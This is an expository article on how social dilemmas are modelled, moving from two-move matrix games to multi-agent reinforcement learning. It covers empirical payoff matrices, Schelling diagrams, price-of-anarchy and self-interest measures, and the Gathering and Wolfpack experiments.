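# From cooperate-or-defect choices to learned policies in the study of social dilemmas

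## The two-move model of cooperation and what it leaves out

A social dilemma arises when each party gains by acting selfishly, or fears exploitation by the others, yet all would do better if all cooperated. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give fisheries, grazing pastures, fresh water and irrigation systems as examples. Each user profits from taking a little more, but if everyone does, the resource fails. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, describe the same tension as ubiquitous in social, biological and computational systems.

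Most research on cooperation is based on a very small model. Two players each choose between two moves, which the modeller has labelled "cooperate" and "defect" in advance. A table with four payoffs, called a matrix game, determines what each player receives. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports that a 2018 Google Scholar search for the name returned 49,600 results.

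Since 2017, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have used simulated worlds instead of two-move games. In this branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents move around and gather food, clean a river, block a path or wait. No move is labeled "cooperate", so an observer has to judge cooperation from how an agent behaves over many moves.

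### Four payoffs, four conditions

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with four possible payoffs, each of which has a conventional letter. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 (R, for reward). If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 (T, for temptation) and the cooperator gets 0 (S, for "sucker"). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, for punishment).

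A player who cares only about the payoff from a single round should defect whatever the other does, since defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two such players end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection (here 3 against 1).
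2. R > S. Mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector (3 against 0).
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other, which would bring an average of 2 a round instead of 3.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. At least one motive to defect exists.

When T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, a motive called greed. When P > S, a player does worse by cooperating alone than by defecting along with the other player, and this motive is called fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses both words only for differences between payoffs, not for feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both motives, and two other classic games contain one each.

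| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but defecting is safer if the player doubts that the partner will cooperate. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating.

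Researchers have modelled climate policy as each of the three games, which call for different remedies. A Prisoner's Dilemma needs outside enforcement, a Stag Hunt needs assurance that others will act, and Chicken needs some way to stop each country from waiting while others pay.

### Repetition and patience

The gloomy prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma concerns a single round. When Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, the two men often cooperated. Players who will meet again can make their later moves depend on earlier ones. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. A player using grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the other defects once and then defects for good.

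Either strategy puts a price on defection, but the price falls due later, so its force depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses this patience. A payoff in the next round counts for γ times its face value, one in the round after that for γ², and so on. The discounted return adds them all up, with r₀ as the payoff now and r₁, r₂ and the rest as the payoffs to come:

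$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

A player whose partner will retaliate permanently gains 1 by defecting now, getting 4 instead of 3. The player then loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3, and these losses have a discounted total of 2γ/(1 − γ). The gain and the losses are equal when γ is 1/3. Defection is therefore better at γ = 1/4, where the losses total 2/3, but worse at γ = 1/2, where they total 2. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), so a larger temptation payoff T requires a higher γ to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat happens to have the same threshold with these payoffs. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gains 1 at once and loses 3 in the next round, a discounted loss of 3γ, which equals the gain when γ is 1/3.

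The discount factor can also be read as the probability that another round will follow, and experimenters use it this way to create games with no known end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that ended at random with ones of fixed length in the laboratory. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the size of the effect was close to what theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

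Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. However patient two players are, always defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Results called folk theorems show that, among sufficiently patient players, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player more than that player could secure unaided. Theory alone therefore does not determine which equilibrium people will reach, so Dal Bó and Fréchette look to the experimental data.

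### Why researchers value so small a model

In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) contrast matrix games with the staged experiments of earlier social psychology. Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, for example, needed electrical equipment and an accomplice who pretended to receive shocks. Such experiments are hard to replicate and can take a lot of work for one data point, and the accomplices may subtly influence participants.

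An experiment based on a payoff table needs no actors, and researchers everywhere read the table the same way, so they can run an identical experiment with students and with people in remote communities. An experimenter can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken by changing a single payoff. Given the payoffs and a player's beliefs about the other player, researchers can also calculate the best strategy and compare it with what people do. When people depart from that strategy, researchers can refine their assumptions. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, for example, assumed that people dislike unequal payoffs and showed that this changes the best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

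Leibo and colleagues depart from the matrix-game tradition but credit it with a large literature on how reciprocity, reputation and norm enforcement can stabilise cooperation, and on the effects of spatial arrangement and social networks. They argue that realism is not a virtue in itself, and that if a richer model led to the same conclusions as a payoff table, Occam's razor would favour the table. However, they object that matrix games omit five features of real dilemmas that may alter the conclusions.

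### Five omissions along an irrigation channel

Neighbours whose fields lie along one irrigation channel might agree on the hours when each can open the gate to their field and on days for clearing silt together. A two-move model would reduce the season to a choice between keeping the agreement and taking extra water, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model may well describe the neighbours' incentives correctly.

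The choice, however, takes a whole season to carry out. A farmer who keeps the agreement opens the gate at the right hour, shuts it when the turn ends, checks the bank for leaks and turns up with a spade in spring. None of these acts is cooperation on its own. Hertz and colleagues make the same point about small choices such as walking forward, greeting someone or opening a door, which amount to cooperation or defection only as a sequence. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has past and future rounds, but each choice in it is instantaneous. Field research gives some reason to think this matters. Hertz and colleagues report that in long-lasting fisheries, the rules mainly govern where, when and how people harvest, not how much.

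Whether opening a gate is cooperative or selfish also depends on the circumstances. A farmer who opens it at six in the morning may be taking their turn, but at seven they may be stealing water from the neighbour downstream. During a flood, opening it may help everyone if it takes pressure off the bank. The labels therefore apply to the farmer's policy, the rule for deciding when to open the gate. Very different acts can also serve the same end, as when one neighbour cooperates by mending leaks and another by keeping strictly to the hours.

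The two-move model also leaves out degrees of cooperation. One farmer shuts the gate five minutes late, another leaves it open all night once a month, and a third does so whenever the others are away. A modeller with only two labels has to decide how many stolen hours make a farmer a defector, and that choice may affect the findings.

Players of a matrix game choose their moves at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. But if a farmer walks towards a neighbour's gate after dark, the neighbour may go out to meet her before she touches it, and she may turn back. Decisions like these are only roughly simultaneous, because each person can still adjust after seeing some of what the other has begun to do. Hertz and colleagues add that people in a shared space can often read intentions from where others stand and look, with little reasoning about what the others think. Staggered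 timing also lets people take turns. Hertz and colleagues cite turn-taking in real irrigation systems, and laboratory experiments in which participants with unequal access to a shared resource rotated its use.

The farmers also have only partial information. The farmer at the far end of the channel can see that the water is low, but can't tell from that whether someone upstream took it, the bank leaked, or the spring weakened. In the standard repeated game, each player learns the other's last move exactly, and both tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation rely on that. A farmer who retaliated whenever the water fell would sometimes punish a neighbour who had taken none.

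Game theorists can fix some of these problems while keeping their models small. They can add intermediate levels of contribution, let one player move first, or add noise to what each player learns about the other. Hertz and colleagues criticise the classical models with two players and two actions, not game theory in general. Even with these changes, the modeller must decide beforehand which moves count as cooperation and assume that a player who has chosen to cooperate knows how. Here Hertz and colleagues borrow the statistician L. J. Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which people can foresee everything that matters to their plans, and large worlds, in which they must sometimes deal with problems as they arise. Modelling the channel as a payoff table assumes that the neighbours live in a small world.

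### States, policies and learners

Researchers who want to restore these features can describe the channel as a Markov game. The state is the full situation at one moment: the water level in each stretch, the position of every gate, the silt on the bed and where each farmer stands. At every time step, each player makes a small move, such as stepping forward or turning a gate. The state and the players' moves determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that "Markov" means rewards and next states depend only on the current state and moves, not on earlier ones.

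Leibo and colleagues point out that a matrix game, such as the two-move model, is a special case of a Markov game, with a single state that both players observe completely. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when it has cooperative and defecting policies whose payoffs meet the four conditions.

Under partial observation, each player sees only part of the state, such as the stretch of channel in view. A policy is a rule that maps what a player observes to the probabilities of its next moves. Tit-for-tat is a very simple policy whose only input, after the first round, is the other player's last move. A policy for the channel has to cover gates, spades and neighbours at every water level. In the studies that Hertz and colleagues describe, each agent stores its policy in a neural network.

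Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error. The agent starts with more or less random moves, receives rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy to raise its expected discounted return. This return is calculated as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, except that γ discounts each time step rather than each complete choice to cooperate or defect. In a Markov game, the benefit of cooperating may arrive hundreds of steps after the effort, so even a patient agent may give it little weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

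An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If a neighbour becomes quicker to retaliate, an independent learner registers only that taking water out of turn now brings less reward. Since all the agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Du and colleagues list this among the central difficulties of the field, because methods guaranteed to find the best policy for a lone agent lose that guarantee when other agents are learning too.

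Leibo and colleagues accept the difficulty deliberately. They want to know what social effects emerge when each agent follows a particular learning rule, and people in real dilemmas also learn among others who are learning. Their agents do not reason about one another's learning, which Leibo and colleagues describe as a kind of bounded rationality. The threshold of 1/3 applies to a player whose partner is already set to retaliate, but two independent learners have to discover both cooperation and retaliation before their patience can matter.

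## How a game with many moves is classified as a social dilemma

Independent learners' failure to cooperate means little unless cooperation would have brought them higher rewards and they had an incentive to defect. In a matrix game, researchers can check this by comparing four payoffs. A Markov game does not specify these payoffs, so researchers have to obtain them by having policies play the game.

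### Two players

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies. One set implements cooperation, the other implements defection, and no policy belongs to both. Suppose that play begins in a particular state, and write V(π, π′) for the discounted return that a player can expect from following policy π while the other player follows π′. A cooperative policy C and a defecting policy D then produce the four familiar payoffs:

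$$R = V(C, C), \qquad S = V(C, D), \qquad T = V(D, C), \qquad P = V(D, D)$$

The game is a social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs meet the four conditions used for matrix games. Each payoff now covers a whole course of play. The classification depends on the two sets of policies as well as the game, so the same game might not qualify with other sets.

Nobody can work out V by hand for policies stored in neural networks, so Leibo and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They borrow the method from empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace to studies of bidding and pricing from around the year 2000. For a two-player Markov game, the procedure has five steps:

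1. Train agents under varied conditions, so that they learn different policies.
2. Choose a social behaviour metric, a number that expresses how selfishly a policy behaves, and measure every policy on it.
3. Set two thresholds. Policies below the lower one count as cooperative, and policies above the higher one count as defecting.
4. Draw policies from the two sets and play them against each other in all four pairings.
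5. Repeat with fresh draws until the average returns settle, and enter the averages in a table, the empirical payoff matrix.

As an example with invented numbers, consider two farmers on the irrigation channel. The metric is how many minutes a week a farmer takes water outside the agreed hours, and the thresholds are 10 and 60. Training has produced five policies, which score 2, 7, 35, 80 and 120 minutes. The first two are cooperative and the last two are defecting, and the modeller excludes the policy at 35 minutes. The modeller then runs four episodes of each pairing and records the harvest in sacks of grain.

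| Pairing | First farmer's return in each episode | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 33, 27, 31, 29 | R = 30 |
| Cooperator with defector | 15, 9, 10, 14 | S = 12 |
| Defector with cooperator | 41, 36, 35, 40 | T = 38 |
| Defector with defector | 20, 15, 19, 18 | P = 18 |

R exceeds both P and S, and 2R (60) exceeds T + S (50). Greed (T − R) is 8 and fear (P − S) is 6, so on these averages the channel is a Prisoner's Dilemma. However, four episodes is a very small sample, and a pair of defectors scored no more in their worst episode than an exploited cooperator did in its best. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) worked out how many samples such a table needs to approximate the underlying game closely enough.

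### More than two players

With five farmers, the matrix would need 32 cells, one for each combination of choices. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, a plot that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. Its horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate. One line shows what the remaining player earns by cooperating, and another shows what that player earns by defecting.

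Let c(k) be the payoff from cooperating when k of the others cooperate, and d(k) the payoff from defecting. In this notation, a game with N players is a sequential social dilemma for Hughes and colleagues if it meets three conditions:

1. c(N − 1) > d(0). Each player earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. c(N − 1) > c(0). Each player earns more when all cooperate than by cooperating alone.
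3. d(k) > c(k) when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The payoff c(0), which Hughes and colleagues write as R_c(0), is what a lone cooperator earns, or S in a two-player game, because the number in brackets counts only the other cooperators in their two-player examples. The notation can be confusing because elsewhere in their definition the number counts all cooperators, which would make R_c(0) a cooperator's payoff when there are no cooperators.

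At each point along the diagram's axis, a player gains by choosing the action with the higher line. The number of cooperators therefore falls where the defection line is higher and rises where the cooperation line is higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defection line is higher throughout, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the defection line starts higher and ends lower, so mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria. In Chicken, the defection line starts lower and ends higher, so play settles with one cooperator and one defector.

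Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five farmers can spend 4 units of effort on clearing silt. Every farmer's crop is worth 2 if nobody clears, 4 if one farmer does, 7 if two do, and 10 if three or more do. The diagram would plot these payoffs:

| Other farmers who clear silt (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from clearing, c(k) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Payoff from not clearing, d(k) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

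Each farmer does better by staying at home whatever the others do, but each earns only 2 if everyone stays at home, compared with 6 if everyone clears. All three conditions hold, and both fear and greed are present.

Yet five cleaners are too many, because three farmers can do all the useful work. With three cleaning, the group earns 38 in total instead of 30, and if the farmers rotated the job each season, they would average 7.6 each instead of 6. The definition allows this because Hughes and colleagues drop the two-player condition 2R > T + S, which rules out games where taking turns earns more than mutual cooperation. A two-player game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 would also meet their definition, although players who alternated would average 4 instead of 3. In one of their experiments, groups of five agents did well with two doing most of the cleaning. A reader of a Schelling diagram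 therefore can't assume that the group gains from every additional cooperator. To help, Hughes and colleagues add a dotted line showing the group's average return when the player in question defects.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a stricter definition, which requires the group's total return to rise whenever one player switches from defection to cooperation, whatever the others do. For two players, this restores the condition 2R > T + S and adds T + S > 2P. The silt example does not meet this requirement, because a fourth cleaner lowers the total from 38 to 34. It is a social dilemma only under the looser definition, even though the farmers' temptation to stay at home is the same. Researchers have not settled on the stricter definition, and *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, still follows that of Hughes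 and colleagues.

### Players who are not alike

These definitions treat the players as interchangeable, but players can differ in position, as when the farmer at the head of a channel reaches the water first. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, extend the two-player definition to such cases. They apply the four conditions to each player's own payoffs and call the dilemma asymmetric if at least one of R, S, T and P differs between the two players.

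One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers. The second prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to their own sentence in every outcome.

| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prisoner | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Second prisoner | −6 | −8 | −5 | −7 |

Each row meets the conditions on its own. But the second prisoner's best outcome is worse than the first prisoner's worst, so someone comparing their prison sentences directly might mistake a successful defector for the victim. Demir and colleagues rescale each prisoner's payoffs so that S becomes 0 and T becomes 1. R is then 0.67 and P is 0.33 for both prisoners, so they face the same dilemma.

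The fourth condition in Demir and colleagues' definition requires greed in both agents or fear in both agents. This excludes some games that look like dilemmas. Suppose the upstream farmer has the payoffs of Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) and the downstream farmer has those of the Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1). The upstream farmer's only motive to defect is greed, and the downstream farmer's is fear. In the single equilibrium, each farmer cooperates half the time at random and averages 2, whereas mutual cooperation would bring them 3 and 4. Both have a motive to defect and both lose by it, yet the definition excludes the game. It would be enough to require that each agent have at least one of the two motives, even if the motives differ.

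For larger groups, Demir and colleagues draw a separate line for each type of agent, such as agents that earn half the usual reward for an apple and agents that earn 1.5 times the usual reward. The horizontal axis still shows only the number of cooperators, not which agents they are. Leaving out their identities is harmless in what Wellman and colleagues call an anonymous game, where payoffs depend only on how many others choose each strategy. On a channel, one defector at the head may do more damage than two at the far end, and plotting only the number of cooperators would average over that difference.

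### Who decides which policies cooperate

All of these definitions apply only after someone has sorted the policies. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may leave some policies in neither set, since cooperation usually comes in degrees. In the invented example, the farmer who stole 35 minutes a week was left out of the analysis. If training mostly produced farmers like this one, the matrix would describe only two rare kinds of behaviour.

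Moving the thresholds can also change how the game is classified, even if the water and the policies stay the same. Suppose the modeller raises the upper threshold from 60 to 100 minutes, so that only the most extreme policy counts as defecting. Two defectors might then drain the channel and harvest 6 sacks each, while a cooperator paired with a defector might get 8 and the defector 42. With R still at 30, the payoffs again meet the conditions, but P (6) is now smaller than S (8), so the game is Chicken instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

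A different metric would classify the farmers differently. A farmer who takes water only during the allotted hours but never helps clear silt cooperates if the metric is stolen water and defects if it is silt removed. In one of their games, Leibo and colleagues count how often an agent fires a beam, which is a sensible measure only if aggression is the main way to defect in that game. The score may also depend on the partner. A farmer who retaliates against theft will look peaceful beside an honest neighbour and aggressive beside a thief, so the modeller has to decide which partners to use when measuring the policy.

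Researchers often avoid using the thresholds. Leibo and colleagues measured how policies from different training environments behaved, then labeled each policy by its environment. For example, they classed policies from conditions that produced little aggression as cooperative, without applying a separate cut-off to each policy. Hughes and colleagues enforced the labels by altering the environment. They prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left, or removed their ability to clean up waste, and they added a small group reward to encourage the remaining agents to cooperate in the cleaning task. This makes the labels clear, but an agent that cannot pick the last apple never had to learn to leave it, and it may receive a different reward from a cooperator that was free to choose.

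### A third policy

Even if the policies are labeled perfectly, a table with two policies can be misleading about what rational players would do. Wellman and colleagues list several ways an empirical game differs from the game it represents: the simulator may be only approximate, the payoffs contain sampling error, and the table usually covers only some of the possible strategies. Running more episodes reduces the sampling error but doesn't add the missing strategies.

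This example adds an invented policy, E, to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. A farmer who follows E keeps to the hours as long as the neighbour does, and guards the gate once water goes missing. The table shows what the row policy earns against each column policy.

| | Against C | Against D | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |

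With only C and D in the table, the one equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player earns 1. When E is added, two players who both follow it earn 3 each. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, since switching to C also brings 3 and switching to D brings 0.5. Mutual E is therefore an equilibrium missing from the smaller table, and its payoff is three times that of mutual defection.

This equilibrium is slightly fragile. C does just as well as E when the partner follows E, so a player could drift from E to C. If the partner played C more than five times in seven, defection would again be the better choice.

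Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium with these payoffs, because a player who switches to E against a defector gets only 0.8 instead of 1. But if the guard at the gate recovered slightly more water, so that E earned 1.2 against D, the player would gain 0.2 by switching. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium of the table with C and D, but not of the larger game. An equilibrium among the policies a modeller picked may therefore fail once players can choose others.

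A player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching strategies alone. In an exact equilibrium, every player's regret is zero. In the altered example, a player's regret at mutual defection is zero within the smaller table and 0.2 once E is available. Researchers can look for regret that a table misses by training a new agent against the supposed equilibrium to see whether it earns more. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) describes such a check for an auction, using a learner with many more strategies available than the original table contained. If the new agent earns more, the supposed equilibrium is false. If it doesn't, a better learner might still do so, which means the check can refute an equilibrium more easily than confirm one. Wellman and colleagues describe this kind of search as part of a cycle in which analysts add strategies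 to the table and solve it again. A researcher who only wants to show that a Markov game meets the 2017 definition can stop after two sets of policies.

### Measures that need no labelled policies

Other researchers have tried to do without the two sets, and ask how much a group loses through self-interest. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use a ratio called the price of anarchy:

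$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{highest total return under any joint policy}}{\text{total return in the worst equilibrium}}$$

They count a Markov game as a social dilemma when the ratio exceeds 1. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the two players earn a total of 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so the ratio is 3.

Duque and colleagues applied this test to a simulation that had already been classified as a social dilemma using Schelling diagrams. *InvestESG* (2024) introduced the simulation, in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors move money among them. In its Schelling diagrams, each company either always pays for mitigation or never does. When investors cared only about profit, a company always earned more by not paying, but average profits rose with the number of companies that paid, which is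 the pattern of a social dilemma.

When Duque and colleagues trained agents in the default model, without fixing the random climate events in advance, the estimated price of anarchy was close to 1. They then gave investors such strong incentives to favour responsible companies that the investors effectively ignored their own profits, but the outcome hardly changed. In a real dilemma, these incentives should have made a difference. A simplified mathematical analysis suggested that the explanation lay in how much each dollar of mitigation reduced climate risk. In a dilemma, this effect must be large enough for the companies to gain if they all mitigate, but too small for a company to gain from its own spending alone. With a single company and a single investor, where individual and collective interests coincide, mitigation rose substantially only when Duque and colleagues had multiplied the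 default effect by about 30. In the full model they multiplied it by 70 and obtained a dilemma.

The two studies used different measures, and one used fixed behaviour while the other used learned policies. An estimated ratio near 1 could also mean that the trained agents never found the better outcome. Still, the discrepancy is a good reason not to rely only on a Schelling diagram for two hand-picked behaviours.

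The price of anarchy also has a weakness. Because it adds up everyone's returns, it can exceed 1 in a game that isn't a social dilemma. For example, two players start with 1 each, and the first can give up her 1 so that the second gains 3. If she acts in her own interest, she keeps her 1 and the total is 2. Giving it up would raise the total to 4, so the ratio is 2. But she would only lose by giving, so the game lacks the mutual benefit that defines a social dilemma.

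The self-interest level of Willis and colleagues measures how much agents must care about one another for the dilemma to disappear. In a group of N agents, each keeps a share s of its rewards and divides the rest equally among the others. At s = 1, the agents are entirely selfish. At s = 1/N, each receives an equal part of the group's total, so whatever is best for the group is best for every member. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate.

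In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two cooperators earn 3 each whatever the value of s. A player who defects against a cooperator keeps 4s and receives nothing from the other player, so cooperation is better when s is below 3/4. Against a defector, a player receives 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperation is again better when s is below 3/4. Players who hand over more than a quarter of their rewards therefore have no reason to defect.

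This calculation still relies on C and D. For Markov games, Willis and colleagues estimate the level from training alone. They first train selfish agents, then lower s step by step and look for the largest s at which the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best total. In Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch thins out, the average total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the self-interest level lies between those two values of s. At 0.29, an agent gets two-fifths as much from an apple that another agent picks as from one it picks itself. For Clean Up, where agents must clean a river before apples grow, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29.

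These estimates depend on how well the agents learn. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more than seven agents that shared all their rewards, so the best group total in the experiment was well short of the best possible one. The estimates also depend on where training starts. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of s than agents that had already become selfish in a group.

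The most informative result came from Externality Mushrooms, a five-agent game whose immediate rewards suggest a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. Sharing rewards did not increase the group's total. Willis and colleagues then returned to labelled policies to draw a Schelling diagram, which showed that the total was highest with one defector and that agents were generally better off cooperating. Cooperating benefits an agent because each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gains when others eat the new ones.

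Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Any one of them would have gained by switching to green mushrooms, but they never discovered this. The obstacle was temporal credit assignment, the difficulty of connecting a reward with a move made many steps earlier, though an observer who saw only their low returns might have diagnosed a social dilemma. Agents that began alone and met the others one at a time did learn to eat the green mushrooms. With fewer players, each share of a green mushroom is larger, so the benefit was easier to notice.

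## Gathering and Wolfpack, where similar payoffs led to different behaviour

The difficulty of learning a useful policy kept the mushroom eaters poor, and it also shaped behaviour in Gathering and Wolfpack, the two games that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, even though trained policies in both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. From those payoffs, someone using a two-move model would expect the same behaviour in both games.

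### The rules

Both games take place on a grid of squares, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At every step, a player can move forward, backward, left or right; turn left or right; fire a beam; or stand still. The player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side.

In Gathering, two players collect apples. An apple is worth 1 to the player who picks it, and it grows back after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead. A player who is hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a fixed time. Tagging earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is gone.

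In Gathering, how much a player gains by tagging the other, which temporarily removes it, depends on how quickly apples appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch yields 10 apples every 100 steps and that one player could pick 20 in that time. Two players who never tag get 5 each. A player who removes the other for 50 steps gets all 5 apples that appear in that time instead of 2.5, minus any it missed while aiming. If the patch yielded 60 apples every 100 steps, each player would pick 20 whether or not the other was there, so tagging would gain nothing.

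In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey, and capture it by touching it. If the second wolf is within a certain distance, called the capture radius, at that moment, both wolves receive a team reward. Otherwise the wolf that made the capture receives a smaller reward and its partner gets nothing. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger team reward with a story in which scavengers may steal the carcass from a lone wolf, while two wolves can guard it.

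### How the agents learned

Each agent is an independent learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how good each move is. The estimate Q(o, a) is the discounted return that the agent expects if it makes move a after observing o and then plays as well as it can. The agent corrects these estimates in the light of experience:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right]$$

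Here r is the reward the agent has just received, o′ is what it sees next, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent rates a step forward at 2, the step brings an apple worth 1, and the agent rates its best next move at 3. With γ at 0.99, the step now looks worth 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to about 2.2.

The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each move. Agents started by choosing every move at random and still chose one in ten at random by the end of training. Each agent learned from a constantly refreshed store of 100,000 recent steps, or about 100 episodes. Its network received only the current view, so the agent could not remember earlier parts of the episode.

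### Scarce apples and shared prey

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in versions of Gathering with different regrowth and tagging times. They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired the beam, divided by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples grew back slowly or tagged players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

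Agents from the peaceful conditions counted as cooperators and agents from the aggressive ones as defectors. On that basis, some versions of Gathering were not social dilemmas, but most of those that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to take all the apples. Fear comes, less obviously, from the risk of being the only peaceful player. Two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player who meets an aggressive one loses time in the same way but never gets the apples to itself.

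In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues counted how many wolves were within the radius at each capture. A larger team bonus and a larger radius both raised the average. Part of the increase from the larger radius may come from the measure itself, because a larger radius also counts wolves that merely happen to be nearby. If the radius covered the whole map, every capture would count as joint even if the wolves ignored each other.

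In joint hunts, either the wolves found each other first and then went after the prey, or one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner. Both forms of cooperation would count as "cooperate" in a payoff table, but they require different skills and carry different risks. If the partner always hunts for itself, a wolf waiting beside the prey still gets the team reward when the partner makes the capture, but a wolf still crossing the map to find its partner may get nothing. The payoff S, for cooperating with a defector, can therefore depend on which form an agent has learned.

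In their introduction, Leibo and colleagues describe both Gathering and Wolfpack as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but their results for Wolfpack also include Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the setting. Someone who modelled Wolfpack as a choice between two moves, and knew the payoffs for each setting, would not have expected the same behaviour in all of them.

### Which skill is harder to learn

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment. They compared two network sizes, different discount factors, and stores of experience that held 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps.

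| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Less discounting of the future | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language summary by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), adds that agents with larger networks tagged more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

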